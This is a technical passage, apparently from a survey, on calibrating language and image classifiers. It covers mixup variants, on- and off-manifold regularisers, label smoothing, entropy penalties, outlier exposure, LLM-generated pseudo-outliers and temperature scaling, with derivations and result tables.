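$$\tilde{h} = \lambda h_l(x_i) + (1-\lambda) h_l(x_j).$$

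The rest of the network then continues from $\tilde{h}$, and the label is the same weighted average as before. The reasoning is that hidden states represent the meaning of the text more directly than word vectors do, so a point between two of them is more likely to be meaningful. In image models, manifold mixup needed much more training than ordinary mixup to reach a low ECE. After 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, Thulasidasan and colleagues measured an ECE of 22% with manifold mixup and 4.7% with ordinary mixup, on the same 18-layer architecture. After 2,000 epochs, the ECE with manifold mixup had fallen to 6%.

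The choice of layer matters. Kong and colleagues, who used both methods as baselines for BERT, applied manifold mixup to the features from BERT's last layer. If a single linear layer turns those features into logits, the logits of the mixture are simply the weighted average of the two original sets of logits. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows what this does to ordinary inputs. Take two classes, and suppose that every example has the same margin $m$ in favour of its own class. A mixture of examples from different classes then has a margin of $(2\lambda - 1)m$, and its confidence matches its label when

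$$m = \frac{\ln\bigl(\lambda/(1-\lambda)\bigr)}{2\lambda - 1}.$$

For $\lambda = 0.7$ this gives a margin of 2.1, and for $\lambda = 0.9$ it gives 2.7, which correspond to confidences of 0.89 and 0.94 on unmixed inputs. The calculation doesn't take the classifier's accuracy into account, so these confidences would suit a classifier that is about 90% accurate but would make one that is 99% accurate underconfident. The margins are not strict limits, because mixtures of two examples from the same class keep a one-hot label and still push the margin up.

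### The on-manifold regulariser

Kong and colleagues have a different worry about mixup. Realistic inputs presumably occupy only a small, curved part of the space of all possible vectors, which researchers call the data manifold. A straight line between two training examples may leave it, and then the model learns graded answers in places where no real text will ever fall. Their on-manifold regulariser is meant to keep the artificial examples close to real ones. For each training example $x$ with label $y$, it works as follows:

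1. Pick a random partner $\tilde{x}$, with label $\tilde{y}$, from the same batch.
2. Add a random number between −0.0001 and 0.0001 to every coordinate of the embeddings of $x$.
3. Pass the result and the partner through BERT, and compute how the distance between their features would change with each coordinate.
4. Move every coordinate by 0.0001 in the direction that reduces the distance. Then clip the result so that no coordinate ends up more than 0.0001 from where it was in $x$. Call this point $x'$.
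5. Give $x'$ the label $y' = 0.9y + 0.1\tilde{y}$.

The regulariser is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new label and the model's output $p(x')$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(y', p(x')\bigr) = \sum_k y'_k \ln \frac{y'_k}{p_k(x')},$$

which is zero when the two agree. The training procedure adds it, with a weight of 1, to the usual cross-entropy loss on the unaltered examples. (A second regulariser, for inputs far from the training data, serves a different purpose.)

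Step 4 as published would move each example away from its partner, although the stated aim is interpolation. The paper defines "cosine distance" as the inner product of the two feature vectors after scaling each to length 1. This is actually cosine *similarity*, which is largest when the vectors point the same way, and the algorithm subtracts its gradient. The error is most likely in the notation, and the experiments probably used one minus the similarity. The released training code should show which sign they used.

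The sign may matter less than it seems, because the step is so small. Each word piece has an embedding of 768 coordinates, so the step can move it by at most $0.0001 \times \sqrt{768}$, or about 0.003. Mixup moves an input and its label the same fraction of the way to the partner, such as 10%. Here the label moves just as far, but the input barely moves.

### How close this comes to label smoothing

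Consider the limiting case in which the input does not move at all, so that $x' = x$. This analysis does not appear in Kong and colleagues' paper, but it follows from their formulas. The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy between $y'$ and the model's output, minus a term that doesn't depend on the model. Cross-entropy is linear in the label. Averaging the loss over random partners therefore has the same effect on training as averaging the label first, and the average label is

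$$\mathbb{E}[y'] = 0.9\,y + 0.1\,\pi,$$

where $\pi$ is the vector of class frequencies in the training set. With 15 equally common topics, the target is 0.907 for the correct topic and 0.0067 for each of the others. The ordinary loss on the same example still has a one-hot target. The two losses have equal weight, so together they act like a single loss with the target

$$0.95\,y + 0.05\,\pi,$$

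or 0.953 for the correct topic and 0.0033 for each of the rest. Label smoothing with a strength of 0.05 would give 0.95 and 0.0036. The two differ noticeably only when some classes are much more common than others, since the regulariser moves probability towards the common ones.

Kong and colleagues argue that their method is more adaptive than label smoothing because each artificial example involves at most two classes, while label smoothing spreads probability over all of them. This is true of a single artificial example, but the partner is random and changes each epoch. If the input contains no information about the partner, the best the model can do is predict the average label across partners.

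The method could be more than label smoothing for two reasons. First, the step is tiny but not random, and neural networks can be very sensitive to small changes in a well-chosen direction, so $x'$ may carry some information about its partner. Second, training lasts at most ten epochs, so each example is paired with at most ten partners and the average is noisy, though examples of the same class help reduce the noise.

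Their own experiments allow a rough test. With the on-manifold regulariser alone, they varied the radius of the step from 0.00001 to 0.01:

| Radius | ECE, 15 newsgroups | ECE, 20 newsgroups |
|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 9.2% | 11.6% |
| 0.00001 | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| 0.0001 | 4.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.001 | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.01 | 2.8% | 5.0% |

At the smallest radius the input barely moves, yet the regulariser already achieves about 70% of the best reduction in either column. Its results are also close to those of ordinary label smoothing, which reached 4.4% and 6.2% on the same data. The graded labels therefore probably account for most of the reduction. Larger radii reduce it further, at least on these two closely related datasets, and that additional gain may come from the interpolation itself. The default setting of 0.0001 is in the range where the method is hard to distinguish from label smoothing.

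### Pairing easy examples with hard ones

Both mixup and the on-manifold regulariser choose partners at random. Park and Caragea (2022), in *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup*, choose them according to how the model has coped with each example. They first fine-tune the model once and record, at every epoch $t$, the margin between the logit of the correct class and the largest other logit. The average over all $T$ epochs is the area under the margin (AUM):

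$$\text{AUM}(x, y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(z_y^{(t)} - \max_{k \neq y} z_k^{(t)}\Bigr).$$

An example with margins of 1, 3 and 5 over three epochs has an AUM of 3. One with margins of −1, 0.5 and 2 has an AUM of 0.5, because the model misclassified it at first and learned it slowly. The median AUM splits the training set into an easy half and a hard half. For BERT on SNLI, the sentence-pair task that Desai and Durrett also used, the median was 3.5.

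In a second round of training, every example gets two partners from the opposite half. Park and Caragea compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit and take absolute values, which gives each example a "saliency" signature. The partners are the examples whose signatures have the highest and lowest cosine similarity to the original example's. The method then mixes the model's summary vector of the original text with that of each partner, with $\alpha = 0.4$. The original example contributes 80% of the loss and the two mixtures 10% each.

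The idea behind the pairing is that a model should have intermediate confidence on a blend of an easy and a hard example. Blending in a similar example is meant to help calibration on in-distribution inputs, and blending in a dissimilar one is meant to simulate domain shift.

For softmax and cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k - y_k$, so the signature records only how the model distributes its error over the classes and contains no information about the words in the text. In a task with two classes, both entries equal one minus the probability of the correct class. Every signature then points in the same direction, so every cosine similarity is 1 and no partner is more similar than another. One of the three tasks, deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, has two classes. Yet replacing the saliency step with random pairing raised BERT's ECE on that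 task from 1.7% to 6.0%. Either the experiments used a gradient with more information than the one described in the paper, or something else about the pairing changed.

The rest of the ablation partly supports the intended split in roles between similar and dissimilar partners. Removing the dissimilar partners improved BERT's ECE on SNLI from 1.9% to 0.6% but worsened it on all three tests of domain shift. On one of these, a set of sentence-completion questions called HellaSWAG, ECE rose from 4.3% to 12.6%. Removing the similar partners instead raised it even more, to 18.9%, so the two kinds of partner don't have separate roles.

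### Underconfidence on unmixed inputs

Mixup trains a model mostly on blends of examples, but users give the model unblended texts or images. Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020), in *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that there is no reason to expect good calibration from this. Mixup makes confidence change linearly between examples, but the true class probabilities need not do so. If two classes never overlap, an input 30% of the way from one to the other may belong to the first class with certainty. Mixup still gives it a label of 0.7 for that class, because the label is based on the mixing proportion and not on how often real inputs at that point belong to each class.

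They tested the argument on five image datasets, averaging over many networks:

| Dataset | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, mixup |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 11.6% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| Bird species | 2.4% | 14.2% |
| Car models | 2.1% | 18.1% |

The bird and car networks were harmed most. They had been pre-trained on a large image collection, which makes them the nearest equivalent here to a fine-tuned language model. On cars, accuracy with mixup was 86.7%. Since confidence cannot exceed 100%, overconfidence can account for at most 13.3 points of ECE, and the remaining 4.8 points or more must come from underconfidence.

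By contrast, *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2021) proves that mixup improves calibration in certain high-dimensional statistical models, and that the benefit grows with the model's capacity. Bai and colleagues proved that plain logistic regression is overconfident in high dimensions. A method that lowers confidence, such as mixup, will help an overconfident model, and a model with more capacity has more overconfidence to remove.

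The theorem and the experiments are therefore compatible. CIFAR-100, the only dataset in the table where mixup helped, is also the only one where ordinary training left a large error. Maroñas and colleagues suggest instead that the classes of CIFAR-100 are related linearly, but they don't test this, and the size of the initial error is a simpler explanation that fits all five rows. It also fits the results for language models. Ordinary mixup lowered BERT's ECE in Kong and colleagues' experiments, where the ECE started high, and raised it in Park and Caragea's, where it started low.

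Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, find that rescaling the outputs after training usually does not fix mixup's calibration problem. In their experiments mixup left models "less calibratable", meaning that ordinary training did better once both were corrected after training. Such a correction can undo underconfidence that is uniform across examples, so the result suggests that mixup also blurs differences between examples that the model ought to treat differently. A comparison of raw ECE scores can therefore favour mixup while a comparison after rescaling favours ordinary training, a reversal that *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) also warns about.

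Some changes to mixup training give real examples more influence over the final confidence. Wang, Li and colleagues change the training so that the model can learn from the original one-hot labels. Park and Caragea reserve 80% of the loss for unmixed examples. Maroñas and colleagues add a penalty on the squared difference between average confidence and accuracy within a batch, which cut the ECE of their mixup models from 18.1% to 2.8% on cars and from 14.2% to 5.0% on birds. But when a network gets nearly all its training examples right, matching confidence to training accuracy pushes confidence towards 100%, and the penalty did little for models trained without mixup.

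Other researchers try to make better mixtures, so far mainly for images. Noh, Park and colleagues (2023), in *RankMixup*, argue that a weighted average of two labels may not describe the blended image accurately, so they train on rankings instead. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) argues that blending pixels produces images so unlike real ones that what a model learns about confidence from them hardly carries over to real ones, and proposes mixing images by their meaning. For text, the corresponding step would be to write a message that is 70% about one topic and 30% about another, and to label it accordingly.

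## Training towards uniform outputs

Interpolated examples lie between real ones, but text from outside the known classes may lie anywhere. Two networks that give the same outputs on the training examples have the same training loss, even if one gives unfamiliar text a confidence of 0.07 and the other 0.99. Ordinary training therefore does not penalise high confidence on text unlike the training data.

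One way to reduce overconfidence is to add a loss term that favours uniform outputs, which give every class the same probability. Label smoothing and the entropy penalty do this on the training examples. Later methods do it on pseudo-outliers, which are inputs generated artificially or taken from other datasets to stand in for out-of-distribution inputs. The main difficulty with these methods is choosing the pseudo-outliers.

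### Softening outputs on the training data

Label smoothing, which *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (2020) credits to Szegedy and colleagues, replaces the one-hot label $y$ with

$$\tilde{y}_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 15 topics, the target is 0.907 for the correct topic and 0.007 for each of the others. Some versions share $\varepsilon$ among the incorrect classes only, which makes little difference when there are many classes. As with mixup's labels, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by a finite margin, here about 4.9.

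Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* that label smoothing improves calibration but also packs the internal representations of each class into a tight cluster. The logits then carry less information about which other classes an example resembles. Losing this information doesn't harm calibration on familiar inputs, but it might have helped to recognise an input that fits no class well.

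The entropy penalty works on the model's output instead of the label. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum of $\ln K$ when the output is uniform. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtract it from the loss with a weight $\beta$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p_y - \beta H(p).$$

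If $u$ is the uniform distribution, label smoothing amounts to adding a multiple of $D_{\text{KL}}(u, p)$ to the ordinary loss, and the entropy penalty amounts to adding a multiple of $D_{\text{KL}}(p, u)$. The order matters for very confident outputs, because the first divergence grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero, while the second never exceeds $\ln K$.

With two classes, the loss on a training example that the network can fit freely is lowest when $pm = 1/\beta$, where $p$ is the confidence, $m$ is the margin between the logits and $\beta$ is the weight of the entropy penalty. A weight of 1 gives a confidence of 0.78, a weight of 0.5 gives 0.90, and a weight of 0.1 gives 0.99995, which barely limits confidence. Pereyra and colleagues found that the best weight ranged from 0.1 for small photographs to 2.5 for machine translation. They chose the weight using accuracy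 and similar scores, and reported the same kinds of scores. On handwritten digits, for example, the penalty cut the error rate from 1.28% to 1.17%. These results show that the penalty is a useful regulariser, but they are not evidence about calibration.

Kong and colleagues object that the entropy penalty can lower confidence that was justified. The same is true of label smoothing, since both methods favour the same level of confidence for every training example, clear or ambiguous. A target of 0.907 is close to BERT's accuracy of 87.4% on the 15 newsgroups, so it may be about right on average, but it is too low for a message that names three ice hockey teams and a goalkeeper. Pereyra and colleagues also describe a version that penalises only outputs with entropy below a set threshold, but those are the most confident outputs, so the objection still applies. In practice the harm may be small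 when a model is overconfident nearly everywhere, and the entropy penalty was one of the strongest competing methods in Kong and colleagues' own experiments.

Both methods apply only to familiar text during training, so any effect they have on unfamiliar text is a side effect of smaller logits. Neither trains the model to treat unfamiliar text differently.

### Why confidence can grow far from the data

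In some networks, high confidence far from the data is a mathematical consequence of the architecture. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within region $l$ its logits are a linear function, $V^l x + a^l$. Suppose that no matrix $V^l$ has two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ such that

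$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1.$$

The proof follows the points $\alpha x$ along a straight line from the origin as $\alpha$ grows. The regions are convex and finite in number, so the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. There, every logit changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the logit with the largest slope and the others keeps growing. Suppose the two logits in that last region are $0.5\alpha + 1$ and $0.2\alpha + 3$. At $\alpha = 10$ they are 6 and 5, and the confidence is 0.73. At $\alpha = 30$ they are 16 and 9, and the confidence is 0.999. Dividing both logits by a fixed temperature above 1 only increases the $\alpha$ needed to reach the same confidence.

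Hein and colleagues checked this on image classifiers by multiplying random noise images by a growing factor until confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They contrast these classifiers with radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of terms that shrink towards zero with distance from each training example. Far from all the training data, every logit is close to zero, so the output is close to uniform.

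The theorem does not apply to BERT. BERT's attention and activation functions are not piecewise linear, it normalises the scale of its input vectors, and no text corresponds to an ordinary sentence multiplied by 30. The more general point still applies, that a network's behaviour away from its training data depends on its architecture unless training constrains it. Chen and colleagues measured an average confidence of 96.3% on strings of random words, which suggests that fine-tuned language models have the same weakness for other reasons.

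### Choosing the pseudo-outliers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, add a second term to the usual loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\bigl[-\ln p_y(x)\bigr] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\bigl[D_{\text{KL}}(u, p(x))\bigr].$$

The first average runs over labelled examples and the second over pseudo-outliers, so the classifier can stay confident on familiar inputs. But the space of unfamiliar inputs is too large to cover. Lee and colleagues illustrated this with two classes of points in a plane. When they scattered 100 pseudo-outliers over a square with sides of 100 units, the classifier still had large areas of high confidence around the labelled points. When they put the same number in a square with sides of 40 units, closer to the data, confidence was high only on the labelled points and low across the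 rest of the larger square. The smaller square has 6.25 times as many pseudo-outliers per unit of area, and each extra dimension would multiply that ratio by 2.5.

For images, Lee and colleagues therefore trained a generator alongside the classifier. The generator's loss favours images that a second network scores as real but for which the classifier's output is nearly uniform. Together, these two terms push the generated images towards the edge of the real data. The method detected unfamiliar images better than ordinary training did, but they tuned its settings on 1,000 images from each source they later tested it on.

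Their experiments with real images as pseudo-outliers show how much the choice of images matters. A classifier of house numbers trained with CIFAR-10 photographs as pseudo-outliers became almost perfect at detecting other kinds of photograph as well. For pictures of scenes, its AUROC rose from 61.8% to 100%. When the roles were reversed, the CIFAR-10 classifier learned to detect house numbers, but its AUROC on pictures of scenes fell from 40.7% to 34.8%. House numbers all look alike, so learning to be uncertain about them did not help the classifier detect other kinds of image.

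Random noise is an even narrower choice. Hein and colleagues trained classifiers to give uniform outputs on noise images. In a second version, they did the same with noise altered to make the classifier as confident as possible. The table gives average confidence for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Random noise | Altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
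| Altered noise | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Both versions lowered confidence on house numbers and on noise like that in their training. They did not lower it on CIFAR-100, whose photographs show different objects but otherwise look much like the training data.

### Outlier exposure

In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) replace the generator with a large, varied collection of real data. Their loss is the same as Lee and colleagues', except that it uses cross-entropy to the uniform distribution instead of KL divergence, which makes no difference to training.

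They tested the method on text as well as images. They trained small recurrent networks on three labelled datasets for five epochs, then for two more with sentences from Wikipedia as pseudo-outliers. The test inputs came from ten other sources, including emails, weblogs, image captions and restaurant reviews. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting outliers by the model's confidence.

| Labelled training data | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
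|---|---|---|
| 20 newsgroups | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| Questions sorted into 50 types | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| Film-review sentiment | 61.6% | 89.3% |

On the newsgroups, a threshold that caught 90% of the foreign texts also flagged 42.4% of the genuine messages before outlier exposure, but only 4.9% after it. Replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg gave about the same AUROC for the film-review classifier (90.1%), so the choice of collection doesn't seem to matter much as long as it is varied. Distorting the training data with noise didn't work, because the network learned to recognise the noise. Editing the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the training data helped, because otherwise the network could tell the two apart by superficial cues and learn little else.

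These large gains may partly come from detecting a text's source instead of its subject. Two of the ten test sources for the film-review classifier were other film reviews and Yelp reviews, to which the labels "positive" and "negative" still apply. This is domain shift, and a detector that flags such reviews rejects inputs that the classifier could answer. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC from 54.3% to 85.9% on the other film reviews and from 54.2% to 92.7% on Yelp. None of the text experiments included the harder test of detecting new classes from the same source as the training data.

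Some of the image experiments come closer to it, with mixed results. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised the AUROC from 87.9% to 93.3%. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%, and for a classifier of 365 kinds of scene tested on 69 other kinds, it rose from 61.5% to 63.1%.

Hendrycks and colleagues also report better calibration, again on images. Half of their test inputs were OOD, and they counted every answer to those as wrong. For CIFAR-10, the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 19.4% to 9.3%, with temperature scaling in both cases. Most of that gain could come from lower confidence on the OOD inputs, so it is weak evidence of better calibration on in-distribution inputs.

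Modern language models are pre-trained, unlike the text classifiers in this study, and may have less room for improvement. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found that models such as BERT detect OOD text better than earlier networks, which often did worse than chance. However, pre-trained models may also need very few real outliers. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021), a pre-trained image model reached an AUROC of 96% at telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, and 98.7% after the addition of one image from each outlier class. Those images came from the same classes the model had to detect, so the result applies when developers know which outliers to expect.

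### The off-manifold regulariser

Kong and colleagues make pseudo-outliers for text without any additional data. Their off-manifold regulariser pushes each training example away from the region of realistic inputs and penalises confidence there. For an example $x$ with label $y$, it works as follows:

1. Add a random number between −0.001 and 0.001 to every coordinate of the embeddings of $x$.
2. Pass the result through BERT, and compute how the cross-entropy loss for the label $y$ would change with each coordinate.
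3. Move every coordinate by 0.001 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back so that the largest shift of any coordinate from its place in $x$ is exactly 0.001. Call this point $x''$.

After step 3, every coordinate has moved by between 0 and 0.002 in the direction that raises the loss. In a text of 150 word pieces, which has 115,200 coordinates, about half will have moved by more than the 0.001 limit. Step 4 clips those moves to 0.001 and leaves the other coordinates unchanged.

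The regulariser is the average negative entropy of the model's output at these points. Together with the on-manifold regulariser, which trains on slightly mixed labels at nearby points $x'$, the full objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln p_y(x)\bigr] + \lambda_{\text{on}}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\text{KL}}(y', p(x'))\bigr] - \lambda_{\text{off}}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(p(x''))\bigr],$$

where $\theta$ stands for all of the model's parameters. Kong and colleagues set both weights to 1. Each training step then evaluates the model on three versions of every example and computes two additional gradients to construct them, so it costs considerably more than ordinary fine-tuning.

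Hein and colleagues search for the noise on which the classifier is most confident. Step 3 is similar, but it raises the loss instead. On a correctly classified example, this first lowers the probability of the correct class, and confidence rises again only if the step moves the example well into another class. The off-manifold regulariser therefore does not target the points where the model is most overconfident.

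### Entropy or cross-entropy

Kong and colleagues reward uniform outputs through entropy, whereas Lee and colleagues and outlier exposure use the divergence from the uniform distribution. Both are lowest at the same point, but they push the model there with very different force. The gradients with respect to logit $i$ are

$$\frac{\partial(-H)}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(\ln p_i + H), \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{CE}(u,p)}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \frac{1}{K}.$$

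For a model with two classes, the size of the gradient on the larger logit is:

| Confidence | Negative entropy | Cross-entropy to uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

When outputs are nearly uniform, the cross-entropy and entropy terms push them towards uniform with almost equal force. At outputs of 0.99 and 0.01, cross-entropy pushes about eleven times as hard as the entropy term. The entropy term's force peaks at a confidence of about 0.82 and then weakens, so it does little to correct the most overconfident outputs.

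This may suit pseudo-outliers that lie very close to real text, even though it looks like a flaw in a remedy for overconfidence. A strong push towards uniform outputs at $x''$ would also lower confidence at $x$, where the ordinary loss trains the model to be certain. Wikipedia sentences are further from the training examples, so the risk is smaller with them. Kong and colleagues do not compare the two penalties on the same pseudo-outliers, so it is unclear whether the gentler one was the better choice for their method.

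### Do small shifts resemble unfamiliar text?

The point $x''$ has the same words in the same order as a training example, with each word's embedding moved by at most 0.001 per coordinate, whereas a real message about an unknown topic contains different words. Like mixup's blended embeddings, these vectors are not real text. If they correspond to any message, it is the original one, whose label is still correct.

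Kong and colleagues argue that the direction matters, citing earlier work in which steps that raise the loss lead off the data manifold, but they did not test this on text. Distance alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of artificial example, because the on-manifold regulariser also worked well in their experiments with a radius of 0.01, ten times the off-manifold radius. Each regulariser is named for what it is meant to do, and nobody has shown that the artificial examples lie on or off any manifold.

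The method is also sensitive to the off-manifold radius. If the radius is too small, ECE rises sharply, because the model has to be uncertain very close to its training examples and becomes underconfident. A radius that is too large worsens detection of OOD text, which Kong and colleagues attribute to the regularisation becoming too weak. This fits the experiments with noise and with distant points in the plane, where a network could satisfy the penalty without becoming less confident anywhere else. Developers therefore have to tune the radius, but with an in-distribution test set they can detect only a radius that is too small.

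The pseudo-outliers may not need to resemble real outliers for the regulariser to help. It improved Kong and colleagues' detection scores on real text, but it might do so by making the model's confidence change less abruptly around every training example. Such smoothing would be closer to the effect of the on-manifold regulariser than to outlier exposure. Testing pseudo-outliers in random directions at the same radius would help to tell the two explanations apart, but Kong and colleagues did not report that comparison.

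### Outliers written by a language model

Large language models can generate pseudo-outliers that are actual text. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to write them. For outliers from a distant field, such as mathematics, they prompted the model for a few seed examples, then used these in a second prompt to get more. For outliers closer to the training data, they put training examples in the prompt and asked for texts in another category. They then removed texts that were invalid, repetitive, or of unsuitable length.

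Their detector is a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that they fine-tuned with three labels. Two are the ordinary ones, such as "toxic" and "not toxic", and the third means OOD. The model does not learn uniform outputs at all, because it has a label for "none of these". They compared it with detection by confidence in a model without pseudo-outliers, and with a three-label model that trained on real texts from the test source. The AUROCs were:

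| Training task | OOD test texts | Confidence | Written outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Mathematics problems | 41.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxic comments | Film reviews | 54.3% | 97.7% | 99.99% |
| Toxic comments | Toxic and harmless statements about minorities | 65.8% | 96.6% | 98.7% |
| Unethical advice | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 72.0% | 84.6% | 94.5% |
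| Unethical advice | Discrimination and hate speech | 53.6% | 74.4% | 86.4% |

The generated outliers worked nearly as well as real ones for the toxicity classifier, but not for the classifier of unethical advice, where the categories overlap more. The third label could also reduce the advice classifier's accuracy on its original task. With outliers about sexual content, drugs and weapons, accuracy was 68.9%, compared with 83.5% for the ordinary two-label model. A smaller generator, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, worked nearly as well, with an AUROC of 95.8% on film reviews.

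The main weakness is that Abbas and colleagues wrote each prompt with the test set in mind. For the mathematics test set, they asked for mathematics problems with worked solutions and the same marker before the final answer that the test set uses. Real users will send texts that developers did not anticipate. In one experiment that partly addresses this, a detector trained on generated mathematics problems and statements about minorities also caught programming problems, with no errors at the chosen threshold. But this was an easy test, because programming and mathematics problems are both very different from online comments.

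The comparison with detection by confidence is also uneven, because only one of the methods used pseudo-outliers. Abbas and colleagues did not test ordinary outlier exposure with Wikipedia sentences, which would show whether writing outliers for the purpose is worth the effort. Many of their test inputs are not strictly OOD, because the labels still apply to them. A mathematics problem is not toxic, and the statements about minorities were either toxic or harmless. Their detector detects a change of source or subject, which is useful for deciding when to bypass a filter but differs from detecting that no label applies. They report no ECE, so their results do not show whether written outliers would also improve the calibration of the answers that the model does give.

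## Rescaling confidence after training

Mixup, label smoothing and pseudo-outliers all change how a model trains, so a developer who picks the wrong strength has to train again and may lose accuracy. Developers can instead train for accuracy, let the model become overconfident, and then correct its confidence using labelled examples it has not seen. This correction takes seconds and needs only the model's output probabilities, and its most common form cannot change the model's answers.

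### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Dividing the logits by a positive temperature $T$ keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, which approaches $1/K$ for $K$ classes as $T$ grows, and a temperature below 1 raises it. For example, a two-class model with logits of 4 and 0 has a confidence of 0.98. A temperature of 2 changes the logits to 2 and 0, which lowers the confidence to 0.88.

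Developers choose $T$ by minimising the cross-entropy loss on a held-out set, keeping the model's parameters fixed. If the model in the example has a margin of 4 on every input and gets 90% of the held-out answers right, the loss is lowest at a temperature of 1.82, which brings the confidence to 0.90. Developers cannot use the training examples for this, because the model may get all of them right.

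In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace temperature scaling to a calibration test that D. R. Cox published in 1958, and prove several of its properties. The loss is a convex function of $1/T$, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. For any single input, raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even by every common measure of uncertainty. Among all distributions with a given entropy, the rescaled one is the closest to the original in KL divergence.

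The method can fail when the model gets every held-out example right. The loss then keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, so the fit pushes all confidence to 100%. This can happen by chance with a small held-out set. For example, a classifier that is 95% accurate will get 50 out of 50 right about 8% of the time. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, or adding a little regularisation to the fit.

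The guarantees also do not hold for generated text, where developers apply the temperature to one token at a time. Mattei and Loureiro give a two-step example in which a higher temperature makes the whole sequence less varied, because it shifts probability towards a first step after which the second is almost certain.

### Results on familiar data

Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with more flexible corrections. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset. Matrix scaling applies a full linear transformation to the logits. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the held-out accuracy of its bin. These are some of their ECEs:

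| Dataset | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 110-layer network | 16.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 25.5% | 2.7% |
| Bird species | 9.2% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 21.1% | 4.3% |
| 20 newsgroups | 8.0% | 4.1% | 4.6% | 9.1% | 3.6% |
| Film-review sentiment | 6.6% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

Matrix scaling did badly with many classes because it overfit. With 100 classes it has 10,100 parameters, and the held-out set had 5,000 images. Vector scaling can give each class a different multiplier, but the multipliers it learned were nearly the same. Guo and colleagues conclude that miscalibration is largely a matter of one overall scale, at least when the held-out and test data come from the same source, which they assume throughout.

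Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes an answer, so any more flexible linear correction risks some accuracy. They still consider the method's success unexplained, since the ideal correction is generally nonlinear even in very simple cases.

### Training for accuracy first

If a model becomes overconfident late in training, stopping earlier can limit the overconfidence but can also lower accuracy, as it would have in Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network.

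Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, make the case for correcting confidence afterwards by splitting the expected loss into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln p_Y(X)\bigr] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\text{KL}}(C, p(X))\bigr]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(C)\bigr]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

Here $C$ is the vector of true class frequencies among all inputs that receive the same output $p(X)$. Refinement error is the lowest loss achievable by correcting the outputs. In the example with a margin of 4 and an accuracy of 90%, the test loss is 0.418, of which 0.325 is refinement error and 0.093 is calibration error. A temperature of 1.82 removes the calibration error, but reducing the refinement error would require a better model.

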